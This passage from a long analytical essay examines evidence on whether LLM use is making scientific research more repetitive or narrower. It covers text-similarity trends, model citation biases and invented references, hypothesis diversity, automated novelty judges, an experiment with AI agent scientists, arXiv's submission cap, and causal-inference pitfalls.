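LLM editing can make wording more alike without changing the research, so Doron-Arad and Mossel also tried to separate ideas from wording. One AI model reduced each matched passage to a statement of at most 20 words. A second model, which saw only these statements, judged that 614 pairs expressed essentially the same idea. There were 139 such pairs in 2025, more than five times the annual average for 2015 to 2020.

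Doron-Arad and Mossel looked for shared ideas only among passages that already matched, and there were many more matches in later years. A random sample of passages from each year would have been a better test. Many of the shared ideas may also be background, such as the statement that warm seas bleach coral. Two papers can both say this and report different discoveries. Doron-Arad and Mossel acknowledge that they didn't measure the novelty of a paper's main contribution. Their results are good evidence that parts of papers have become more repetitive, but much weaker evidence that the research itself has.

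### A rise that began in 2021

Doron-Arad and Mossel found that the largest increase coincided with the spread of LLM-assisted writing, but that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have caused the early part of it.

The published averages suggest that about 40% of the rise had probably happened by 2022, too early for LLMs to have caused much of it. A straight line from 0.432% in 2020 to 1.343% in 2025 would average 0.979% for 2021 to 2025, and the actual average was 0.976%, so the rise was probably close to steady. Some writing tools already used earlier language models, but few scientists can have relied on them, since LLM use was still fairly uncommon even in 2023.

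The starting year is uncertain. Doron-Arad and Mossel compared the yearly averages with patterns that stay flat and then rise in a straight line, starting in any year from 2018 to 2023. The pattern starting in 2021 fit best, with a correlation of 0.99. Their statistical test shows that the order of the years is very unlikely to be random, but it doesn't measure how much better 2021 fits than nearby years. If the true rise were perfectly steady from 2020, a pattern starting in 2022 would still have a correlation of 0.98, and one starting in 2023 would have 0.93. A start in 2022 is therefore quite possible, but that would also be too early for ChatGPT to have caused the rise.

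The pandemic is one possible cause of the early rise. Doron-Arad and Mossel compared papers from 2020 with papers from 2015 to 2019, which could not discuss Covid. Papers from 2021 were the first that could match an earlier passage about it. This could have raised the figures for medicine and psychology in 2021, when the early rise appeared. It would not explain a rise in quantum computing, and the overall increase remained when Doron-Arad and Mossel left out any one of the eight subjects. Removing every passage that mentions the pandemic would be an easy way to test this explanation.

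Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that LLMs accelerated a convergence that was already under way. If so, the rise should have become steeper after 2022, but the averages don't show this. A steady rise could also have had two successive causes, with Covid producing the early matches and LLMs the later ones. The timing therefore rules out LLMs as the only cause but doesn't show whether they contributed.

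### Trends that mostly continued

Bekkerman and colleagues asked whether long-running trends changed after 2022. Their 2.5 million papers included computer science, mathematics and physics papers from arXiv, and health and life science papers from PubMed Central. For each measure, they fitted a straight line whose slope could change in 2022, and tested whether it did.

Most trends continued. The variety of words within short stretches of text did not change significantly in any of the five fields. Scientific terms kept becoming more common, although the increase slowed slightly in physics. Computer scientists were already adopting a standard layout before LLMs, and the share of their papers with the same five sections in the same order rose from 25% to 55% over the decade.

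Reference lists were an exception. In the health sciences, the average list had been growing by 0.9 references a year, but after 2022 it grew by 2.6 a year. Annual growth rose from 1.2 to 3.1 references in the life sciences and fell from 2.1 to 0.4 in computer science. Bekkerman and colleagues suggest that biomedical researchers had started to use LLMs to search the literature, but they have no direct evidence of this. Whatever the cause, the longer lists could lower biomedical disruption scores after 2022 even if the research itself had not changed.

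#### The effect of boilerplate

To measure topic diversity, Bekkerman and colleagues compared random pairs of papers from the same field and year. The distance between two papers is 0 if they use the same terms in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no terms in common. Most pairs have little in common, so the average distances are close to 1.

In a comparison of all the words in the papers, the health and life sciences seemed to be narrowing quickly, which is the effect people fear LLMs will have on science. The average distance in the health sciences had been falling by 0.0012 a year, and after 2022 it fell by 0.0050. In the life sciences, the rate went from 0.0013 to 0.0057.

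Much of the narrowing came from boilerplate. Journals had standardized more of their statements about licenses, data, conflicts of interest and each author's role, so a paper on frog skin and one on bird song shared more words even though their topics were as different as before. Bekkerman and colleagues made a second version of the measure that compares only scientific and technical terms and excludes 105 boilerplate terms, such as "creative commons" and "data curation". With this version, most of the decline disappeared. After 2022, the average distance fell by only 0.0007 a year in the health sciences and 0.0005 in the life sciences, and the change in slope was no longer significant by their standard.

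The list of removed terms also includes "statistical analysis" and "study design". These terms can be boilerplate, but they also describe research, so removing them could hide some real convergence in methods. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the small remaining decline to boilerplate they missed, which is plausible but untested.

The health sciences are the least settled case. In a further test, the evidence favored a faster decline after 2022 by about 7 to 1, but this support disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues left out 2025. When they allowed the trend to change in 2023 instead of 2022, the faster decline was statistically significant. They attribute this to the time biomedical papers take to reach publication. Yet a real effect of LLMs would also be delayed, because many papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT appeared. Testing for a change in 2023 may therefore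 be fairer, though it leaves only two later years of data.

The evidence against a faster decline is better in computer science and mathematics than in the life sciences, where the data can't settle the question either way. Bekkerman and colleagues write that, with only three years of data after 2022, their tests "bound a faster decline rather than rule it out". Measures of topics can also miss changes in the kinds of claims papers make. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, for example, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 39 million papers and found that the share lacking any statement of no effect rose after ChatGPT's release.

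### How repetition can grow while average diversity stays the same

Doron-Arad and Mossel found that papers increasingly resemble recent work, while Bekkerman and colleagues found that most fields are about as diverse as before. Both can be right, because a few very similar pairs barely change the average distance between papers.

Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers in a year. They form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million, pairs, with an average distance of 0.98. If some authors write near-duplicates of other papers, so that 2,500 pairs go from a distance of 0.98 to 0, the average falls by only about 0.00005, because those pairs are 0.005% of the total.

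| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between papers | 0.98 | 0.97995 |
| Papers with a near-duplicate | 0 | Up to 5,000 |

If no paper belongs to more than one of these pairs, half the papers in the field now have a near-duplicate. Searching for each paper's closest match would reveal this immediately, but the change in average distance would be too small to notice, because the yearly averages in Bekkerman and colleagues' data typically deviate from a straight-line trend by 0.0003 to 0.0008. In computer science, where the narrowing is real, the average fell by 0.016 over the decade, more than 300 times as much as in this example.

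The real changes are subtler than near-duplication and would move the average even less, because two papers with one similar paragraph still use mostly different terms. The two studies also use different databases and samples, so nobody has yet shown both patterns in the same papers.

The two measures also describe different problems. A field can still cover all its old topics when many of its papers repeat one another, but the repetition wastes effort and makes the literature harder to search. A falling average distance may mean that the field is concentrating on fewer topics, even if no two papers are alike.

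### The four studies compared

| Study | Measure of AI use | Outcome | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Author's first abstract flagged as LLM-assisted | Output and references | More papers, more books cited, younger and less-cited references | Authors can count as adopters only when they post a paper |
| Yan and Ni | Share of AI-like text | Disruption and breadth of fields cited | Link with disruption becomes positive, link with breadth weakens | Possible gaps in reference records, and a score that reflected only style before LLMs |
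| Doron-Arad and Mossel | None, only the year of publication | Share of text that resembles recent papers | Rises from 0.432% to 1.343% | The rise began before ChatGPT |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | None, only a change in trend after 2022 | Topic diversity, vocabulary, layout and references | Mostly unchanged trends | Only three years of data after 2022, and averages that miss near-duplicates |

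## Experiments on the references and ideas that AI suggests

Studies of published papers can't easily show whether AI changed what scientists work on, because few authors record what a chatbot suggested to them. In experiments, researchers give a model a task that scientists face, such as choosing references or proposing a hypothesis, and compare its answers with what people chose. AI's suggestions would narrow research only if they were less varied than scientists' own choices and scientists followed them. Most of the experiments test only the suggestions, not whether scientists follow them.

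### References suggested from memory

*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) tested which references GPT-4o suggests for 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021. GPT-4o was given each paper's title, abstract and other details, but no search tool, and was asked for as many references as the paper really had. About 43% of the suggestions matched a real publication. Of those, roughly 90% were among the 10% most-cited papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate for the papers' own references.

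A model may give accurate details for famous papers and garble those of obscure ones, so counting only the suggested papers that exist could exaggerate its bias toward famous work. To check this, Algaba and colleagues compared the real suggestions for each paper with an equal number of that paper's most-cited references. The suggestions still had more citations, which is fairly strong evidence of a bias. They were also about as close in topic to the paper as its actual references were, so GPT-4o was mostly suggesting more famous papers on the same subject.

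Newer models show the same tendency. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from language-technology conferences and hid the roughly 64,000 sentences that contained citations. Six models then wrote replacement sentences with the same number of references. The models' references had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people had chosen, with DeepSeek-V3.2 at the top of the range and GPT-5.1 at 3.6. Some of this gap is probably because all the papers appeared after the models' training data ended. A model working from memory couldn't cite the newest research, and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

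Liu and colleagues also looked at why each sentence cited earlier work. People used 19% of their citation sentences to disagree with a paper or improve on it, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. The papers people criticized also tended to be newer and less famous than the ones they cited for background, so a scientist who relies on a model may hear less about recent competing work. But the models cited authors who were further from the paper's own authors in the co-authorship network, which could help scientists find work outside their usual circle.

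### Invented references and search tools

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models without search and found that they invented between 11% and 57% of their references. GPT-5-mini invented far fewer references than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more than the older Haiku 3.5.

| Study | Models | References with no matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Algaba and colleagues | GPT-4o | About 57% |
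| Naser | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Mistral Small 3 | 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Haiku 4.5) |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5.1, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5-72B | 18.1% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 60.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

Some unmatched references are real. Liu and colleagues couldn't match 13.3% of the references that people had chosen. Naser had another model check 75 references classed as invented, and 8 turned out to be real.

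Invented references can't draw scientists toward a topic, but how often a model invents them shows where its knowledge is limited. In one part of Naser's test, the models invented 74% of references when asked for "recent and influential" work and 55% when asked for "seminal and foundational" work. Scientists who use a model without search will therefore get fewer usable references when they ask for recent papers than when they ask for classics.

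Search tools greatly reduce the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that systems with web access still invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. Google's research agent did better in an audit reported in *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which found no invented references among 1,814 in the agent's papers.

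Search could also widen what scientists read. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that reads a whole paper and repeatedly follows up its references. The system found about ten times as many of the papers the authors had cited as an ordinary keyword search did. But following references leads most often to widely cited papers, so this kind of search may favor famous work whichever model runs it.

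The same study raises a problem for all these comparisons. An AI judge found only 51% of human-chosen references to be at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for the best automated selections. People cite for many reasons besides relevance, so a model's selections can differ from theirs without being worse. But an AI judge may favor the same kinds of references as an AI search tool, so the comparison doesn't show that the automated selections are better.

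### Choosing among real papers

Even with a perfect search tool, a model must choose which of the papers it finds to cite. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this step alone. The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. In each of 120 tasks, a model received 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and wrote a short review or opinion piece that cited at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts.

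The models tested were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. If a model were equally likely to cite each paper, the 12 most-cited papers would get 15.6% of its citations by chance. They got between 23.3% and 30.2%, depending on the model. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper had appeared about 30 times.

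The models' favorites largely overlapped, even across companies. Alemohammad and colleagues found that the best mixture of models still had 55% of the excess concentration, so scientists can't remove most of it by consulting several chatbots.

Eight experts did 53 of the same tasks, and the 12 papers they cited most got 18.9% of their citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected by chance for this smaller set. One expert did most of the tasks. Someone with steady favorites would have scored above chance, so the result is informative, but someone who picked papers carelessly would also have scored close to chance. The result would be more convincing if more experts had done the tasks and explained their choices.

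Hiding the citation counts may not have hidden the papers' reputations, because a model can recognize a paper from its title or abstract if it saw the paper in training. The concentration also depends on the limit of ten references. In trial runs without a limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and did not measurably favor particular papers. Real reference lists are longer, but their authors choose from thousands of candidates and have to be even more selective.

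Alemohammad and colleagues then added each round's AI-written papers to the collection and repeated the exercise with eight of the models. By the last round, the original papers made up 8% of the collection but got about 16% of the citations. The models therefore didn't simply start citing one another's work, as some people fear they will.

These experiments suggest that using LLMs would lead scientists to cite more famous papers, yet Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted LLMs cited slightly less famous ones. Many of those authors may have used an LLM only to edit their writing. The study's data also end in mid-2024, before AI agents that search and summarize the literature became common. The experiments may describe what happens when scientists let an LLM choose their references, which few of those authors had probably done.

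### Ideas from 26 models

Ideas affect what science covers more than references do. In OpenAI's study of chat logs, scientists asked the AI to propose the research question in about 23% of idea-related messages. Bao and colleagues ran the largest test of such proposals. They used a model to extract the puzzle each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science addressed, without revealing the preprint's answer. They then asked 26 models from the OpenAI, Llama, Gemma, Phi, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen, Grok and Gemini families to propose hypotheses.

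The papers' authors each rated five of these AI hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 contributed a total of 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Models that answer directly tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same puzzle. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, proposed more varied ones, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in variety between these and the human authors' hypotheses. Since most leading models are now reasoning models, the common claim that AI ideas are all alike may already be out of date. However, the result covers only ideas about puzzles that people had already found, not the choice of which puzzles to study.

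Every model proposed fewer null hypotheses than the human authors did. A null hypothesis here states that an expected effect is absent, for example that a drug makes no difference. Some of this gap may exist because the human authors had preliminary results and may already have known that an effect was absent when they wrote their papers. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that no prompt can give a model this knowledge, but the gap remained when they gave models more information or access to the web.

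The scientists' own preferences may narrow research more than the models do. They were most willing to pursue hypotheses similar to their own ideas. Among the qualities they rated, the probability of being true mattered far more than novelty. If most scientists choose the safest of a model's ideas, varied suggestions won't keep the literature broad. Scientists may also favor the safest of their own ideas when they work without AI, so this preference would narrow research further only if AI offered more safe ideas or made them easier to pursue.

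The ratings are limited evidence of what scientists will do, because the participants knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and because saying that one would pursue an idea is much easier than spending years on it.

### Null claims and spread in 39 million papers

To see whether the wider literature shows similar patterns, Bao and colleagues examined the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share that included a statement of no effect had been rising, perhaps because of reforms that encouraged researchers to report negative results. It fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared, especially in medicine.

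Bao and colleagues tested whether AI editing could be responsible by having a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019. The share of null statements didn't change, so simple polishing is an unlikely cause. Abstract length is another possible explanation. If each sentence has a 3% chance of containing a null statement, 74% of ten-sentence abstracts will contain none, compared with 78% of eight-sentence ones. Comparing abstracts of equal length would settle this. Larger datasets could also have raised the share of abstracts without null statements, since small effects are more likely to be statistically significant in large samples.

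They also measured each field's spread as the average distance from its papers' embeddings to their centre. A few outliers hardly affect this average, unlike knowledge extent, which uses the farthest paper. According to the study's summary, the field's spread contracted after ChatGPT, but the detailed results describe a contraction only in medicine, after a brief expansion.

The pandemic could also explain the result in medicine, because a surge and then a decline in Covid papers could change both the centre and the spread. Bekkerman and colleagues, who compared scientific terms in full papers, found no clear change in the health sciences after 2022, though that was also their least settled field. The two results don't settle whether medicine has narrowed since ChatGPT's release, and neither links a narrowing to scientists' use of AI.

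### Automated judges of novelty

Asking scientists to rate ideas is slow, so many studies use a model as the judge. Bao and colleagues compared such judges with the scientists' ratings and never found a correlation above 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. At 0.35, the judge's scores account for about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores. The best judge was one that could search the literature. Asking a judge to act as a scientist helped only slightly. The judges gave most ideas moderately high scores and rarely used the ends of the scale.

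Part of the disagreement must come from the scientists, who wouldn't fully agree with one another either. If two scientists' novelty ratings correlated at 0.4, even the ratings of a judge that knew the true novelty of every idea would correlate at no more than about 0.63 with those of a single scientist. A correlation of 0.35 is still weak compared with 0.63, but less weak than it first appears.

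A weak judge can still be useful for measuring averages, because random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of papers. But the judges rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, and if this is a bias, it won't cancel out. If a judge rates AI ideas half a point too high on a ten-point scale, and the share of papers with AI ideas rises from zero to 60%, the average novelty score will rise by 0.3 points even if the papers are no more novel. The scientists rated only the AI hypotheses, so the study can't show whether the judges were biased or right, or how large any bias was.

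Judges that avoid extreme scores are also likely to miss changes in the number of highly original papers, and that number matters more for scientific progress than average originality does.

Seven simpler automated measures that Bao and colleagues tested, including the distance between embeddings, also agreed only weakly with the scientists. The tests measured how far an idea was from the puzzle it addressed, whereas many novelty indicators measure how far a paper is from earlier papers. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about those indicators, but not a direct test of them.

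Training a judge on scientists' ratings seems to help. When Bao and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-14B this way, it picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time. Conference reviewers agree with one another about which of two papers is better 61% of the time, but that is a different task, so the comparison doesn't show that the model judges novelty better than people do. Such a model learns what scientists currently consider novel, so it would need retraining as their views change.

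Some benchmarks avoid human ratings by scoring papers from publication data. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on predicting a score for a paper's scientific value. Citations make up 29.5% of this score, journal prestige 15.3% and disruptiveness 8.9%, so a model could do well by guessing which papers are famous. In some tests, models could also search the databases that supplied the scores. A good result on such a benchmark therefore wouldn't show that a model can recognize an original paper before anyone has cited it.

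### A community of AI agents

The largest experiment on research by AI agents also drew some of its evidence from automated judges. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the study, in which 35 human-run laboratories operated 936 agents for twelve weeks. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. People provided hardware, budgets and research topics, and the agents wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 036* that the study's 43 authors released all the papers, code, reviews and chat logs, so other researchers can check the results.

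Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, they scored the human papers 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance, and the agents' papers 2.01 higher for rigor. If these models also had the preference for AI ideas that Bao and colleagues found, the real gap in novelty would be larger than 0.39.

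A second comparison, limited to research on how models can keep learning without forgetting, showed a much bigger difference.

| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' work was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. According to Maier, however, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, and papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones. The human papers in the table had also been accepted by leading conferences, which select for new methods, while the agents' studies had not gone through any such selection. The real difference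 in novelty is probably somewhere between the two comparisons.

The agents were also willing to report negative results. When negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The shortage of null hypotheses that Bao and colleagues found may therefore be easier to correct than it seems. However, of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% wrongly treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect.

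The project's finding most relevant to narrowing came from controlled trials, in which agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader's approach instead of exploring others. Human scientists do this too, but agents can copy a successful approach much faster.

### Solving problems and choosing questions

The agents' modest record on novelty may seem to conflict with AI's achievements in mathematics. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that month that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In AI research, Nam and colleagues report that their agent beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems taken from recent papers.

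In both cases, people had already chosen the problems and there was a way to recognize success. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a system can generate huge numbers of answers in mathematics because checking each one takes almost no time or money. Tests in biology are slow and expensive, and their results are often ambiguous. There is no quick test for whether a question is worth asking, so a system can't get good at choosing questions just by making many attempts and keeping the successes.

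Agents did less well on more open-ended tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents hundreds of hours of computing time to work on broad questions. The agents ran real experiments and produced a few minor but interesting findings, but they didn't substantially answer the questions. They settled on unpromising approaches too early, even though they had 48 hours set aside for exploration. These agents were from mid-2026, and later ones may do better.

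A model that was excellent at choosing questions could still narrow research if it gave everyone the same advice. Suppose a model could reliably identify the best of 100 possible questions in ecology. One ecologist who asked for advice would benefit, but if 100 asked and all followed the same advice, 99 questions would go unstudied. To keep research broad, the model would have to give different people different advice, which means sometimes recommending a question it doesn't rank first.

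An early result that New Atlas reported in *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts* doesn't settle whether AI assistance is making science less novel. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) looked at a whole collection of ideas that agents generated from the same starting papers. The ideas were coherent but did little to extend the range of research. Scientists who bring their own data and half-formed ideas to a chatbot would probably get more varied answers.

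More capable models seem to reduce some of these problems but not all. In the study by Bao and colleagues, reasoning models proposed more varied hypotheses than simpler models did. But in the citation experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the oldest and smallest models' citations were the least concentrated, so newer models may not fix the tendency to favor the same references.

Better problem-solving could also make research broader. A system that can attempt 4,000 open problems in mathematics will reach some that nobody has had time for. But researchers may stop thinking carefully about which problems matter. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning about a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. When researchers can hand any question to an AI, they may lose their sense of which questions are hard and which are fruitful, making it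 harder to find the few that could open up a new area.

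## Separating an effect of AI from other changes

Suppose a field becomes narrower between 2022 and 2026 while most of its scientists start using LLMs. To decide whether AI narrowed it, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI. They base that estimate on other scientists, other fields or earlier years, all of which differ in ways that have nothing to do with AI.

### Rival explanations

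Scientists who adopt AI already differ from those who don't. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) states its main finding in its title. In the journals covered by *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, articles from institutions in non-English-speaking countries scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher for novelty than other articles before 2023. Suppose 60% of LLM users work at these institutions, but only 30% of non-users do. The users would score about 0.06 standard deviations higher on average even if LLMs had no effect.

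Matching similar scientists controls only for recorded characteristics. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) matched authors and followed them over time, but still lists funding, institutional support, publication pipelines and motivation as possible sources of error.

AI use also differs by field. It spreads fastest where data are plentiful, which leaves out many qualitative social scientists and humanities researchers, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026). If data-rich fields were already narrowing, a comparison between fields will make that older trend look like an effect of AI. Computer scientists, for example, adopted LLMs early, but their topics had been converging since at least 2015.

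The pandemic also makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the number of biomedical papers jumped in 2023, especially in Asia. They think recovery from a pandemic slowdown in 2022 is a more likely cause than ChatGPT, even though the jump came soon after ChatGPT's release. Computer science papers also got longer unusually quickly in 2020 and 2021, so a study that uses those years as its baseline could mistake the end of that growth for an effect of LLMs.

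Politics can also change which topics researchers write about. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examines economics papers after a US "word ban" aimed at terms related to gender, race and the environment. At universities with high federal funding, the share of papers using such terms fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to other universities, though the result is statistically borderline (p = 0.052). LLM use was spreading in the same years, so a study that didn't account for the ban could attribute the decline in these topics to AI.

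Changes in records and article formats can look like changes in research, as the missing references and biomedical boilerplate did. The timing of any AI effect is also unclear. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) found that ChatGPT's influence on scientific language became statistically detectable only in 2024, so researchers who look for a break at the end of 2022 may miss a later one. If they instead try several dates and report the clearest break, they will sometimes find one by chance.

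### Biases that AI itself introduces

AI can also distort the indicators directly, because it changes the references, wording and number of papers that go into them.

Longer reference lists tend to lower disruption scores and raise novelty scores based on pairs of journals. In Bekkerman and colleagues' data, the average reference section of a computer science paper grew from 682 words in 2015 to 1,261 in 2025. The effect of longer lists on citation concentration depends on which papers receive the extra citations, and concentration rises if AI mostly suggests famous ones.

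Invented references have a smaller effect. A citation database usually can't link them to any record, so adding one to a paper's reference list doesn't change the disruption score. If an invented reference replaces a real one, the recorded list gets shorter, which tends to raise the disruption score and leaves fewer pairs of journals to count as novel. Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers and found invented references in about one paper in 277 in early 2026, too few to change an average much. Real references that the database fails to match cause the same bias and are far more common.

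Uniform phrasing makes papers look more alike. *Bridging Language Barriers* (2025) analyzed more than a million arXiv abstracts and found that native and non-native English speakers became more similar in the variety of words they use after ChatGPT's release. Suppose 90% of the average squared distance between two embeddings comes from the topic and 10% from the wording. If LLM editing halves the wording part and the topics stay the same, the squared distance falls by 5% and the distance by about 2.5%. That is more than half the size of the 4.63% contraction that Hao and colleagues reported.

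It is hard to tell from published text how much of this has happened. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) acknowledges that its method can't fully separate new wording from changes in which papers get published. A more direct test would be to have an LLM polish abstracts from before 2022 and recalculate the indicator. Any difference would come from the editing, because the research is the same.

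More papers per author can lower disruption scores, because authors often cite themselves. Petersen and colleagues point out that self-citation increases B, the number of papers that cite both the focal paper and its references. In the earlier example, F is 6, B is 3 and R is 11, for a score of 0.15. If AI helps the author get two more papers out of the same study, and both cite the focal paper and some of its references, B rises to 5 and the score falls to 1/22, or about 0.05. The extra papers also resemble one another, which lowers novelty scores based on the nearest earlier text.

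The table gives the usual direction of each bias. Breadth here means a text-based measure calculated from samples of equal size.

| Change caused by AI | Disruption | Novelty | Breadth | Citation concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reference lists | Lower | Higher on journal pairs | No direct effect | Depends on which papers gain citations |
| Invented or unmatched references | Higher | Lower on journal pairs | No direct effect | Higher if obscure works go missing |
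| More uniform phrasing | No direct effect | Lower on text distance | Lower | No direct effect |
| More papers per author | Lower | Lower on text distance | Lower | Higher if many papers go uncited |

### arXiv's limit on submissions

Journals and archives are changing their rules in response to AI, which can make data from before and after a change hard to compare. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a "stopgap" and reports that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. According to Gault (2026), arXiv had noticed more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more "salami papers", where researchers split one study into several articles.

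A limit like this can make research look broader. Suppose ten prolific scientists each submit six papers a month on a single topic of their own, and 40 others each submit one paper, also on a topic of their own. The 100 papers cover 50 topics, but because the papers are unevenly spread among them, the effective number of topics is only 34. Under the limit, the ten scientists submit two papers each. The archive receives 60 papers on the same 50 topics, and the effective number rises to 48. Someone who compared the two months might conclude that AI had begun to diversify research.

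Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. This increase doesn't show that the limit had no effect, since submissions might have grown faster without it. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the submitter, not to every author, so large collaborations can take turns submitting. Papers per submitter could therefore fall while papers per author keep rising.

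arXiv had already changed other rules. Gault reports that it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science about a year earlier, began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author in January 2026, and announced one-year bans for AI slop in May. The first of these changes alone could raise the average disruption score in computer science, because reviews have long reference lists and tend to score low.

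Researchers can partly correct the series by applying the new limit of two papers per submitter per month to earlier years. For a scientist who submitted six papers in a month, they would still have to guess which two that scientist would have submitted under the limit.

### The same author over time

Comparing each scientist's papers with her own earlier ones removes any lasting differences between scientists. The usual model is

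Score = author's usual level + change shared by everyone that year + β × AI use + error

Here β is the estimated effect of AI. A biologist who has always written unusual papers has a high usual level, so this tendency isn't attributed to AI. Yan and Ni's study of AI-like text and disruption uses this approach and also holds the field constant.

The key assumption is that nothing else affecting the score changes when the author's AI use changes. This assumption often fails because people tend to adopt new tools at turning points in their careers. A scientist may start using AI in the year she gets her own laboratory, and the laboratory might change her research more than the AI does.

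### Difference-in-differences

Researchers can also compare the change among adopters with the change among similar people or fields that didn't adopt:

Effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose two fields have the following effective numbers of topics.

| Field | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI use after 2022 | 106 | 100 | 90 |
| Little AI use | 84 | 80 | 76 |

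Between 2022 and 2025, the field with heavy AI use lost ten topics and the other lost four, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of six topics. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that the first field would also have lost four topics without AI. That assumption is doubtful because the first field was already narrowing faster from 2019 to 2022, when it lost six topics and the second lost four. If that difference had continued, AI would account for a loss of only four topics.

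*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* applies a similar method to 13,847 articles. Before 2023, articles from institutions in countries where English isn't dominant scored 0.217 standard deviations higher for novelty than the rest. Afterward the gap was 0.049, a drop of 0.168, or 0.176 after statistical adjustments. The gap had hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, which supports the assumption of parallel trends, though three years is a short period for checking it.

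The result still doesn't show that LLMs reduced novelty. The study standardized the scores within each year, so the average is always zero, and if one group's score falls, the other's has to rise. Both groups also had access to ChatGPT, and nobody recorded who used it. The change in wording could also explain much of the result. Non-native speakers' unusual phrasing may have placed their abstracts farther from others before 2023, and LLM editing would remove that distance without changing the ideas.

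#### Staggered adoption

Scientists and fields adopt AI at different times, which can completely hide its effect. Suppose two fields would each have kept 100 effective topics without AI. One field adopts AI in 2023 and the other in 2025. Each loses five topics in the year it adopts AI and five more in every later year.

| Field | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2023 | 90 | 85 | −5 |
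| Adopted in 2025 | 100 | 95 | −5 |

If researchers use the early field as the comparison for the late field, the estimated effect in 2025 is zero, even though AI is narrowing both. If the early field were narrowing faster each year, AI would appear to broaden the late field.

The remedy is to compare new adopters only with those who haven't adopted yet. This requires that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without adoption, and that nobody changes behavior in anticipation of adopting. Suitable comparisons are running out, though, because most biomedical papers now show signs of LLM use.

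#### A comparison field built from several others

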